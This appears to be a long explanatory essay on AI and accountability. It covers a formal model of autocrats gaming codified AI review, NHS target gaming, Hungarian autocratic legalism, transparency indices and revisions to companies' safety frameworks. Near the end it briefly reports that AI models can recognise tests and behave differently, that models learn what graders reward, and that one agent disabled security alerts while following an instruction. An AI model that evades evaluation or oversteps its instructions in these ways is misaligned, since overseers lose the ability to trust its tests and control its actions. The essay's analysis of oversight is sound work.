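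Some proposals fall into a grey area where lawyers would disagree about whether they are lawful. Suppose a new government wants to harass charities that criticise it. An official proposes auditing every charity that opposed the budget, and the system flags the proposal. It also flags his second proposal, which is to audit charities that do "political work". He then proposes auditing charities with fewer than ten staff and more than 30 per cent foreign funding, after checking that most of these charities are critics of the government. This proposal passes, and the records show that the agency followed its procedure.

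A leader who tried this with human officials would need many of them to cooperate. In 1972 President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax agency, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters locked the list in a safe and later gave it to Congress. An AI system that applies fixed criteria is less likely to refuse such a request. But the same agency had been running a unit that kept files on thousands of activists and organisations, so human officials do not reliably prevent such abuse either.

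### Three stages and two ways to fail

In the model, a legislature and its agencies first set safeguards, which change slowly because they depend on statutes, staff and budgets. Under pressure to save time or money, the government then decides how widely to use AI-assisted review and how far to standardise it. Finally, a new executive, autocratic with probability δ and democratic otherwise, takes over both the safeguards and the review system.

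Peterson describes the arrangement with two numbers. Scale, *x*, is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review. Codification, *s*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fixed, repeatable and recorded the criteria are. When *s* is low, two offices may treat the same proposal differently. When *s* is close to 1, a proposal gets the same answer every time, so an official who learns what passes in one office can use that knowledge in another.

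There are three safeguards. Access controls limit how many versions of a proposal political appointees can submit. Separating review from operations makes it harder to turn the reviewer's feedback into policy, for instance by keeping the scores from the official who drafts the audits. Quick appeals and remedies shorten the time a harmful decision stays in force.

An autocrat can try open abuse, such as ordering audits of named opponents and hoping that no court stops them. He can also search by trial and error for moves that look lawful, which Peterson calls within-form erosion. Either can end in democratic failure, which in the model means that courts and other overseers can no longer reliably stop or reverse what the executive does, though elections may continue.

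### The chance that something gets through

Trial and error works because each attempt raises the chance that at least one will succeed. Suppose officials can try 20 versions of a proposal at each of ten decision points, and each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing review and doing lasting damage. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 18 per cent. If more predictable feedback raises the chance per attempt to 0.2 per cent, the overall chance rises to 33 per cent.

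Peterson simplifies this process to one formula:

*p* = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η·*x*·*s*))

Here *p* is the probability that an autocrat finds at least one lawful-looking move that lasts long enough to weaken democratic controls. He could expect to find μ₀ such moves without the standardised process, and η more if the process covered every decision and its criteria were completely fixed. Stronger safeguards reduce both μ₀ and η. The exponential exp(−*n*) is the chance of finding no such move when the expected number is *n*.

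Let μ₀ = 0.05, η = 1, *s* = 0.5 and *x* = 0.8. These values are invented because the paper doesn't estimate them. The expected number of successful moves is then 0.45, so *p* is 0.36. Safeguards that halved η would cut *p* to 0.22.

A government could also set a limit for *p* and work out how far it can safely expand. With a limit of 0.2 and the same values, the critical scale is 0.35, so a process that covers 80 per cent of decisions is far too large. Halving η would roughly double the critical scale, to 0.69. But if μ₀ alone were above about 0.22, *p* would not fall below the limit even without AI-assisted review.

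The critical scale is not a tipping point, because the government chooses the limit and nothing special happens when *x* crosses it. Peterson writes that an autocrat's chances rise "sharply" as these systems spread and their criteria become more stable. In this formula, they do so only if scale and codification grow together. If only *x* grows, *p* rises more and more slowly, but doubling both *x* and *s* quadruples the risk that the process adds to μ₀.

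### When more codification stops helping

Codification also makes open abuse harder. An official who must record a reason for every audit will struggle to justify a list of the president's opponents. The model combines the two dangers as follows:

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)·exp(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + η·*x*·*s*

*F*₀ is the probability that open abuse succeeds, and *F* is the total probability of democratic failure if an autocrat takes power. Democracy survives only if open abuse fails (probability 1 − *F*₀) and no lawful-looking move succeeds (probability exp(−μ)). The formula multiplies these probabilities because it assumes the two events are independent.

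Suppose open abuse succeeds 40 per cent of the time without codification, and this chance falls quickly as codification increases, so that *F*₀ = 0.4·exp(−4*s*). The other invented values stay the same, with η = 1 and *x* = 0.8.

| Codification, *s* | Open abuse succeeds, *F*₀ | A lawful-looking move succeeds, *p* | Total risk, *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
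| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The first reforms do a lot of good because there is plenty of open abuse to prevent. By *s* = 0.5 most of that abuse is gone, so further codification deters little but still makes the criteria easier to learn. Total risk is lowest near *s* = 0.22 and then rises.

That turning point depends heavily on the other values. If AI-assisted review covered only 10 per cent of decisions, the turning point would be about 0.70. If safeguards halved η, the turning point would move from 0.22 to 0.37, and the risk at full codification would fall from 0.58 to 0.37. That is lower than the risk with no codification, so even in this model a government with good safeguards may do better with very strict criteria than with none. These figures all assume that an autocrat has already taken power. If the chance of that were one in ten, the overall risk at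 full codification in the original example would be about 6 per cent.

### Why large systems need fixed criteria

Peterson argues that a government that used AI widely while keeping its criteria flexible would run out of reviewers. Suppose the tax agency makes a million decisions a year and its staff can examine 60,000 by hand. If 30 per cent of the AI system's cases are uncertain enough to need a person, the agency can use the system for only 200,000 decisions. To use it for 800,000 with the same staff, the agency must reduce the uncertain share to 7.5 per cent, which means narrowing the range of scores that go to a person and treating recurring cases alike. Hiring more reviewers would also work, but agencies often adopt AI to save on staff.

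Greater scale therefore leads to more codification, and the formula multiplies the two. Safeguards may grow more slowly, since an agency can often expand a software system faster than a legislature can fund an appeals body. A government that cares about democracy may still accept the added risk if its backlog is large enough.

The risk can remain after the backlog is cleared. A later democratic government that wanted to make the system harder to exploit would have to rewrite criteria that many offices share and disentangle systems that depend on one another, and each further change may take more resources than the last. In the example with *x* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.5, it would have to cut *s* by more than half to bring *p* under 0.2. Cutting *s* to 0.35 would lower *p* only from 0.36 to 0.28.

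Peterson proves that a government will stop too early if the cost of further repairs exceeds their benefit before the government reaches the limit. Peterson also says that the political benefit of each repair shrinks as the work goes on, but the paper's formula implies that it grows. Cutting *s* from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers *p* by 0.053, while cutting it from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers *p* by 0.062. The proof still holds, but it depends on repair costs rising quickly, or on the government losing enough everyday efficiency to make further repairs unattractive.

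### Records for overseers, criteria for insiders

In an appendix, Peterson splits codification into auditability, which is how well overseers can trace and challenge a decision, and standardisation, which is how stable the criteria are for insiders trying to get a proposal through. In this version of the model, more auditability always lowers *F* and more standardisation always raises it. The turning point appears only because reforms tend to increase both. If the agency in the example kept standardisation at 0.22 and raised auditability to 1, *F* would fall from 0.33 to 0.21.

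The tax agency could log every version of every proposal and show the log to outside auditors but not to the officials who draft audits. An auditor who found two rejected attempts to target critics just before the foreign-funding proposal would have good reason to investigate.

However, auditability always protects in the model because Peterson assumes that records affect only open abuse. A real log may also help insiders, since an official who can read a thousand past approvals has much less need to experiment, so it matters who has access. Keeping the criteria secret also makes an audit hard to appeal, because the charity doesn't know why the agency chose it.

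### What hospital managers did with targets

England's health service provides some evidence about fixed criteria. From 2001 the Department of Health published yearly star ratings for health service organisations, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers with poor results risked public shame and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results up to 2004.

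Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

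Some managers had learned to meet the targets without improving care, much as AI models can learn in training to produce whatever a grader rewards. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" slower times to fall within the limit. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

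In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed their figures. Nobody checked the data systematically, so the true share is unknown. Official figures for 2004–05 showed hospitals dealing with 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey reported this.

The targets probably improved care as well as changing the paperwork. Bevan (2009) argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that the improvements were real. LSE quotes Nicholas Timmins, a writer on health policy, as having "no doubt" that the targets worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times. Gaming alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between England and the rest of the UK.

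This experience supports Peterson's assumption that people under pressure will learn a fixed boundary and work around it. But managers could exploit loose definitions too. The rules left room for disagreement about what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls put in that category ranged from under 10 per cent in some ambulance services to over 50 per cent in others. It was also unclear when the eight minutes began.

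Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood think the monitoring would probably have failed if he had known how many deaths would trigger an alert, because he would have stayed below that number. They recommend less predictable checks, including random visits by inspectors, whom staff often tip off about problems. They compare this to a speed camera when drivers know where it is but not whether it is switched on. Drivers still know the speed limit, so a government can make enforcement harder to predict without making the law vague.

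### Taking power by lawful steps

The hospital managers gamed a government's rules, whereas Peterson worries about what governments themselves will do. In *Autocratic Legalism*, the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele (2018) studied elected leaders who use legal reforms to remove the checks on their power. Scheppele's main example is Hungary under Viktor Orbán, whose party won 68 per cent of the seats in parliament in 2010 with 53 per cent of the vote. A single two-thirds vote could amend the constitution, so the party could change any law it wanted.

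Many of the Orbán government's changes looked ordinary on their own. It lowered judges' retirement age to 62, which forced out senior judges and opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. It also added judges to the constitutional court while letting individuals bring complaints there. Critics couldn't tell whether Orbán was packing the court or helping it handle a heavier workload.

Scheppele explains that such leaders borrow rules from respectable democracies but leave out the parts that make them safe. The United States lets politicians draw electoral districts to their own advantage, but requires the districts to be nearly equal in size. Germany allows more variation in size, but distributes seats in proportion to the national vote. A leader who combined American line-drawing with German variation in size could steal an election. A checklist that compares each rule with foreign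 practice would miss this, and Scheppele's earlier article *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013) is subtitled "Why governance checklists do not work".

Hungary is only partial evidence for Peterson's model. It shows that leaders can dismantle democratic controls by formally lawful steps and that others copy methods that work, as Poland's government did when it borrowed Hungary's approach to taking over the courts. But Orbán didn't need to search for gaps in the rules he inherited, because he had the votes to replace them. Scheppele emphasises this creation of new law. Javier Corrales, who first used the term "autocratic legalism" for Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela, also included reinterpreting laws and failing to enforce them, which is closer to Peterson's model.

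Leaders without such a majority may rely more on administrative procedures. De Sa e Silva's *Autocratic Legalism 2.0* describes research that tests Scheppele's ideas in Brazil, India and South Africa. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro's government added a conciliation hearing to the process for environmental fines in 2019, then held hardly any hearings in the following months. On paper, the fines remained and offenders gained an extra chance to settle.

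President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries are probably a better example of trial and error. Courts blocked his first order in early 2017 and a revised version soon afterwards. The administration issued a third version that September, with a fuller justification and a different list of countries, and the Supreme Court upheld it in June 2018. The administration did this without AI, under broad constitutional standards rather than fixed criteria.

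Critics saw a discriminatory policy that lawyers had reworded until it passed. Supporters could answer that judges had found specific faults and the government had corrected them, which is the purpose of review. Such disputes don't arise in Peterson's model, where some of the moves that pass are harmful by assumption. Real auditors and judges have to decide whether an official who revises a proposal is complying with the law or evading it.

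Hungary is also an early example of how a later government handles an inherited system. Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in April 2026 and won a large enough majority to amend the constitution. Orbán's appointees could slow Magyar's laws but not block them, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary's new prime minister to remove president and other 'Orbán puppets'* (2026). By August parliament had elected a new president, András Baka, a judge whom Orbán had forced out in 2011. Yet The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* points out that Orbán's constitution and many of his appointees were still in place. This resembles the incomplete repair that Peterson predicts, but Magyar had been in office for only three months. His main obstacles were also constitutional, while Peterson's argument concerns the cost of rebuilding administrative systems.

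Magyar's methods were controversial too. To remove Péter Polt, the 70-year-old head of the constitutional court, his government proposed that the court's judges retire at 70. It gave the public five days to comment on this and other constitutional changes. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compared the proposal to the retirement rule that Orbán's party had used against judges in 2011. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) described the dismissals of Polt and the previous president as dangerous but necessary. *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) reports that many Hungarians broadly support the effort to reverse Orbán's changes, though analysts warn of a backlash. A government can use a lawful shortcut either to restore accountability or to destroy it, so the method is weak evidence of the motive.

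### How much depends on the assumptions

Peterson derives conclusions from a model's assumptions, but doesn't estimate the model from data and leaves its predictions for others to test. The warning about codification therefore depends on whether the model accurately describes what codification does.

The most important assumption is that fixed criteria leave the grey area about as large as before, but in many cases they would shrink it. If a statute allowed the tax agency to audit charities only at random or on listed evidence of fraud, the official would have little use for his foreign-funding test. Peterson accepts in an appendix that the turning point may disappear if the grey area shrinks fast enough.

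Suppose, in the worked example, that full codification closed 90 per cent of the grey area and partial codification closed a proportionate share. As *s* rose from 0 to 1, *F* would then fall from 0.43 to 0.13 instead of ending at 0.58. So the same reform could be the best protection available or a serious danger, depending on how much of the grey area codification closes, which nobody has measured. Peterson doubts that the grey area would shrink this much in constitutional disputes, because officials can settle on a procedure while people still disagree about the underlying values. That is plausible for questions like the limits of presidential power, but less so for routine matters such as a household's income.

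Vague rules also help abusers, which the model largely leaves out. If the law lets the agency audit any charity "in the public interest", the official can target critics on his first attempt, and the vague standard makes it harder to blame him afterwards. In the model, this kind of abuse would have to be included in μ₀, which stays the same however clear the rules become. In the worked example, an autocrat facing no codified criteria has only a 5 per cent chance of finding a lawful-looking move. That seems low for a government with wide discretion. A higher starting risk that fell as the rules became clearer would strengthen the case for codification.

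The assumption that openings at different decision points are independent is also doubtful, because many offices may use the same software. Peterson thinks this makes large systems more dangerous than the formula implies, since a trick that works in one office may work in all of them. But a proposal that fails in one office would then probably fail in the others. Shared software may therefore make a first success less likely but its consequences much worse.

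Peterson predicts that after a change of government, more disputed decisions will pass review where AI-assisted review covers more decisions and uses more stable criteria. The effect should be strongest where officials get quick feedback and can act on it directly. Researchers could test this by comparing agencies in one country that adopted such systems at different times but came under the same new government. They could also count how many rejected drafts preceded each approved decision, if the agencies keep the drafts.

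## Is accountability for AI measurably declining?

Nobody has yet tested Peterson's prediction about changes of government, but researchers publish other figures on how accountable AI companies and governments are. A fair test of decline compares the same measure at two dates and accounts for growth in AI use.

Rising incident counts do not establish that accountability for AI is declining. *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. But many more people were also using AI. *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that generative AI reached 53 per cent of the population within three years. If use doubled between the two counts, incidents per user fell.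 The count also doesn't show whether anyone put the harm right, and it may rise simply because people have become better at noticing incidents.

### When use grows faster than correction

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes "accountability elasticity" as a way to take growth into account. In economics, elasticity is how strongly one quantity responds to another, such as sales to price. Accountability elasticity is how much an institution's capacity to explain decisions, intervene, hear challenges and correct errors grows as its AI system's capacity grows. The essay predicts low elasticity because one more automated decision takes almost no extra work, while each disputed decision needs a person's attention. It cites the American insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied in batches. At that rate, one doctor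 could deny 3,000 claims in an hour, and each appeal would need a separate review.

The essay suggests asking who would review the extra decisions, and who could stop the system, if use grew a hundredfold. It says this needs no formula, but a simple ratio can illustrate the idea. In an invented example, a housing office uses AI for 20,000 decisions in its first year and 80,000 in its third, a rise of 300 per cent. Over the same period, the number of wrong decisions its appeals staff can correct each year rises from 600 to 900, or 50 per cent. Dividing 50 by 300 gives an elasticity of about 0.17.

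| | First year | Third year, same error rate | Third year, better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 20,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Share corrected | 60% | 23% | 90% |

In the middle column, a wronged tenant's chance of redress has fallen by more than half, even though the appeals staff are correcting more cases than before. For the tenant, this is erosion, but a cut in the appeals budget didn't cause it, so the remedy is different. In the last column, the elasticity is still 0.17, yet tenants are better off because the software makes fewer mistakes. A low elasticity is therefore a reason to measure the error rate, but it can't replace that measurement.

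The ratio also undervalues corrections made at the source of an error. Deanna Amato's case against Robodebt was a single lawsuit, but it helped end a practice that had affected hundreds of thousands of people. An office may do more good by fixing its software once than by doubling its appeals staff.

The essay doesn't estimate the elasticity of any real institution. Outsiders would struggle to do so for a leading AI model, because no company in the largest survey of the industry's disclosures publishes detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, revisited a 2021 framework and concluded that many of the problems it had identified now apply even more intensely. Their conclusion compares two dates, but it is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

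### What the Transparency Index can show

That survey is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. People can adapt a foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to many uses. The index awards a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model, such as where the training data came from. Two researchers score each item separately, and the company can then dispute the result.

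The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the fall as a reversal of earlier progress. This third edition was still the latest in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame reported its results in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

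Much of the fall occurred because the researchers scored a different set of companies. Among the nine companies in both of the last two editions, the average fell from about 55 to 49, or six points rather than 17. Most of the remaining fall occurred because four low-scoring newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) replaced companies that had done well. Six companies appear in all three editions.

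| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Whether the scores show a decline depends on the baseline year. All six companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but their average was still modestly higher than in 2023, despite large drops for Meta and OpenAI over those two years.

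Even this comparison isn't like for like, because the researchers kept only nine of the test's 100 items unchanged, revised 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some items became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The rise in 2024 also came partly from a change in method, since that was the first year companies could submit their own reports and disclose new information in them.

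The number of companies willing to submit a report doesn't depend on the wording of the index's items. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit one in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. This overstates the change because the researchers contacted a wider group in 2025. All nine companies scored in both years submitted reports in 2024, and seven did in 2025. Anthropic, one of the two that stopped, still discussed its scores with the researchers at length.

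The best evidence of erosion is specific disclosures that companies have dropped or cut back. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the energy it used for training. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of requests the model should refuse, but Wan and colleagues found neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse, and when the company warns, suspends or bans users, but its documentation for the later o3 model said far less about this. These are selected examples, and IBM moved the other way, rising from 64 points to 95, the highest score in the index's history. Since one company can disclose nearly everything on the list, other companies' secrecy is largely a choice.

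Transparency is only a prerequisite for accountability in Bovens's sense, and the index measures the other elements less well. Earlier editions included questions on whether companies justify their decisions to penalise users and let them appeal. The 2025 edition replaced those questions with others, including how often companies enforce their rules. It also added items on whistleblower protection and internal oversight, which have no earlier scores. The researchers had good reasons to update the list, but the changes prevent comparison over time on the questions that came closest to measuring accountability.

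Companies may also be disclosing more in private while they disclose less in public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) says that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies share information privately. Regulators can act on a confidential report, but voters and journalists have to trust them to do so and will find it harder to tell when they haven't.

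### How companies revised their own promises

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous abilities the company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Some of the main revisions between then and early 2026 strengthened the frameworks, while others weakened them.

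| Revision | Added | Weakened or removed | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fuller process for staff to report breaches | The interval for repeating tests as a model improves grows from three months to six | A longer interval avoids rushed, poorer tests |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security levels, and an approach to models that deceive people | A target of testing at set intervals becomes a plan to test regularly | Expert advice and experience with the first version |
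| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reports on whether safeguards are adequate | Persuasion is no longer a tracked danger, and OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them | Other policies deal with persuasion, and requirements may need to change with the wider risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation, and models that might resist human control | No major commitment | New research and experience with earlier versions |
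| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports, with outside review of some, and a safety roadmap | The promise to pause by itself if its safeguards are not ready | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace |

Other changes attracted less attention. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee working for a foreign state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped a general commitment to test versions of its models given extra training to bring out dangerous abilities. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes.

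Anthropic's 2026 revision is the most important, because the promise to pause had been central to the original policy. Anthropic had a serious reason for dropping it. If a careful company stops and its rivals don't, less careful developers may build the same dangerous technology anyway. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise that lapses under competitive pressure gives the public little protection when it would matter most. OpenAI's clause about rivals has more conditions attached. Before using it, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge for itself that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

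The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, found in its July 2026 AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company scored above a C+. The institute has a cause to promote, but the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support its finding that those companies weakened their commitments.

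It is harder to say whether accountability has declined. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it lowered the standard for judging its conduct and left outsiders with fewer firm promises to hold it to. At the same time, it agreed to publish more about the risks of its models, which gives outsiders more to ask about. In 2023, no public body could punish a company for breaking its own framework. California's SB 53 changed that in January 2026. Large developers must now publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law created accountability where there had been almost none, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

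Regulation can also restore risk assessments that a company has dropped. Wan and colleagues note that Google's addition of harmful manipulation to its framework matches the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists such manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI has signed the same code, so it may have to assess manipulation for European regulators even though it no longer tracks persuasion in its own framework.

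### Why national scores cannot isolate AI

Data on accountability go back much further for governments than for AI companies. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate how political institutions work in practice in nearly every country. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) uses these ratings to build yearly scores for three kinds of accountability, going back to 1900. Vertical accountability covers elections and political parties. Horizontal accountability is the power of courts, legislatures and bodies such as ombudsmen to question and punish the executive. Diagonal accountability covers the press, civil society and citizens who pressure the government from outside. A statistical model combines the three into an overall score.

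V-Dem's recent reports mostly use a broader measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and includes checks on the executive by courts and legislatures. The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, according to figures compiled by the Pew Research Center (2026). *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that legislative constraints on the president fell most, losing a third of their value in a year and reaching their lowest level in over a century, while the scores for elections held steady.

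Other organisations reported a much smaller decline. Freedom House lowered the United States from 84 to 81 out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit lowered it from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10. All three organisations agree on the direction, but the size of the decline depends on the experts' judgement and what they count.

None of these scores can show how AI has affected accountability. V-Dem's accountability indices measure constraints on a government's executive, so a company that hides its test results doesn't affect them directly. They also contain no question about automated decisions. A welfare office could replace every caseworker with software, and the national score might not change. When a score does change, much else has usually happened that year. Nord and colleagues attribute the American decline to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, and their summary does not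 cite AI as a cause.

The international figures are also evidence against any large general effect so far. AI has spread almost everywhere since 2022, yet according to the V-Dem Steering Committee's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*, most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015, though more had declined than improved. AI could still be weakening appeals offices and complaint lines in ways that national scores are too coarse to detect.

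The American decline matters for AI policy, whatever caused it. Congress is supposed to check what the executive does about AI, including its campaign against state AI laws. If Congress constrains the president less in general, it will probably do so on AI too.

### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of that legislature on 3 November 2026, taking at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives to the Republicans' 173, and the Senate by 56 to 44. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. AI has become an election issue quickly, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT at the previous midterms in November 2022. Responsibility was also clearer than usual, because one party had held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Powell and Whitten would expect voters to punish a government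 under those conditions.

The poll shows that voters cared, but not what they wanted. The question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a new data centre's effect on her electricity bill may have had no view on hiring software. Respondents could also say that several issues weighed heavily. The result is good evidence that AI has become an election issue, but weak evidence that voters identified a particular failure and blamed the right people for it.

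Democrats have promised many investigations since the election. Tech Policy Press, where Lau and colleagues write, is tracking lawmakers' statements on subjects including AI companies, chip exports, surveillance and the White House's ties to industry. Democrats have also signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. These remain promises, because the new committee chairs don't take over until January 2027, and it isn't settled who would lead the investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. If each committee investigates part of the subject, Congress may develop its own problem of many hands.

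Some correction began before the new members arrived. Commerce Department officials had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, on suspicion of smuggling restricted AI chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The department says it followed proper procedure. *The New York Times* published a story about a former Megaspeed executive on 29 October 2026. A Republican committee chairman, Brian Mast, then released records showing that the Republican administration had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of foreign firms subject to export restrictions. After a newspaper and a legislator raised the alarm, the executive acted within weeks on a suspicion it had known about for at least a year.

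The state results may matter sooner to someone like the nurse in Denver. Democrats gained attorney general's offices in five states, and attorneys general enforce many of the state laws on AI. The cases they bring will be easy to count, so an increase in enforcement is one of the few promised improvements that researchers could measure from the start.

### Erosion, absence and improvement

The evidence for erosion is strongest where a company has cut back specific disclosures or dropped a specific commitment. OpenAI and Meta disclose less about their main models than they used to, and Anthropic has given up its promise to pause. Congress's checks on the president also weakened in 2025, but nothing suggests that AI was the reason.

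In many of the most worrying gaps, something needed for accountability was missing from the start. New York's complaint line for hiring software apparently never worked, and no company ever published the usage figures that would let outsiders compare growth in AI with growth in correction. Improvement is clearest in the law. Before 2026, California did not specifically require AI developers to report safety incidents or follow their own frameworks, and now it requires both. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. It is too early to know how much either change will achieve.

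These trends don't amount to a general decline in accountability for AI. Nobody measured accountability for most of these decisions before people started using AI for them, so even a large decline would be hard to detect. A more plausible worry is that, as in the housing example, an office corrects more mistakes every year and still falls further behind. Random checks of past decisions would reveal the error rate, but to detect this problem, agencies would also have to publish how many decisions their AI systems handle and how many mistakes the agencies correct.

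## Do the same mechanisms appear in the technical oversight of AI systems?

Random checks reveal an agency's error rate only if its unchecked decisions resemble the checked ones. People who oversee AI models rely on the same assumption, but it is less reliable in their case because some models can recognise a test and behave differently.

AI companies train a large language model in stages. It first learns from a huge amount of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks whether computer code works. Before release, company staff and outside assessors run evaluations, which are sets of test tasks. After release, monitors look for harmful behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's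 AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the monitor is typically another advanced model. It reviews the actions of an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks) and the reasoning text the agent writes as it plans them.

### Gaps in the instructions

A company has to decide how it wants a model to behave before it can train or test for that behavior. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, which ranks instructions in a chain of command. Neither developers nor users can override OpenAI's root-level rules. Developers who build products on the model can direct it within those rules, and users can direct it within the limits that OpenAI and the developer set. If a user gives two conflicting instructions, the later one generally prevails. This arrangement is simpler than the American dispute over state AI laws because one company writes the rules and decides which of them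 prevail.

But a ranking doesn't settle what an instruction means. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it did so because models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge situations their instructions don't address. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style and added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction.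 OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects to the user level, so users can override it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the spec. He objects that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. In one example, a user asks the model to order pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions the user's severe peanut allergy. Few people would dispute that the model should ask about the allergy before ordering, but the example doesn't help it decide what to do when a user needs a job finished tonight and the only quick method would overwrite a colleague's files.

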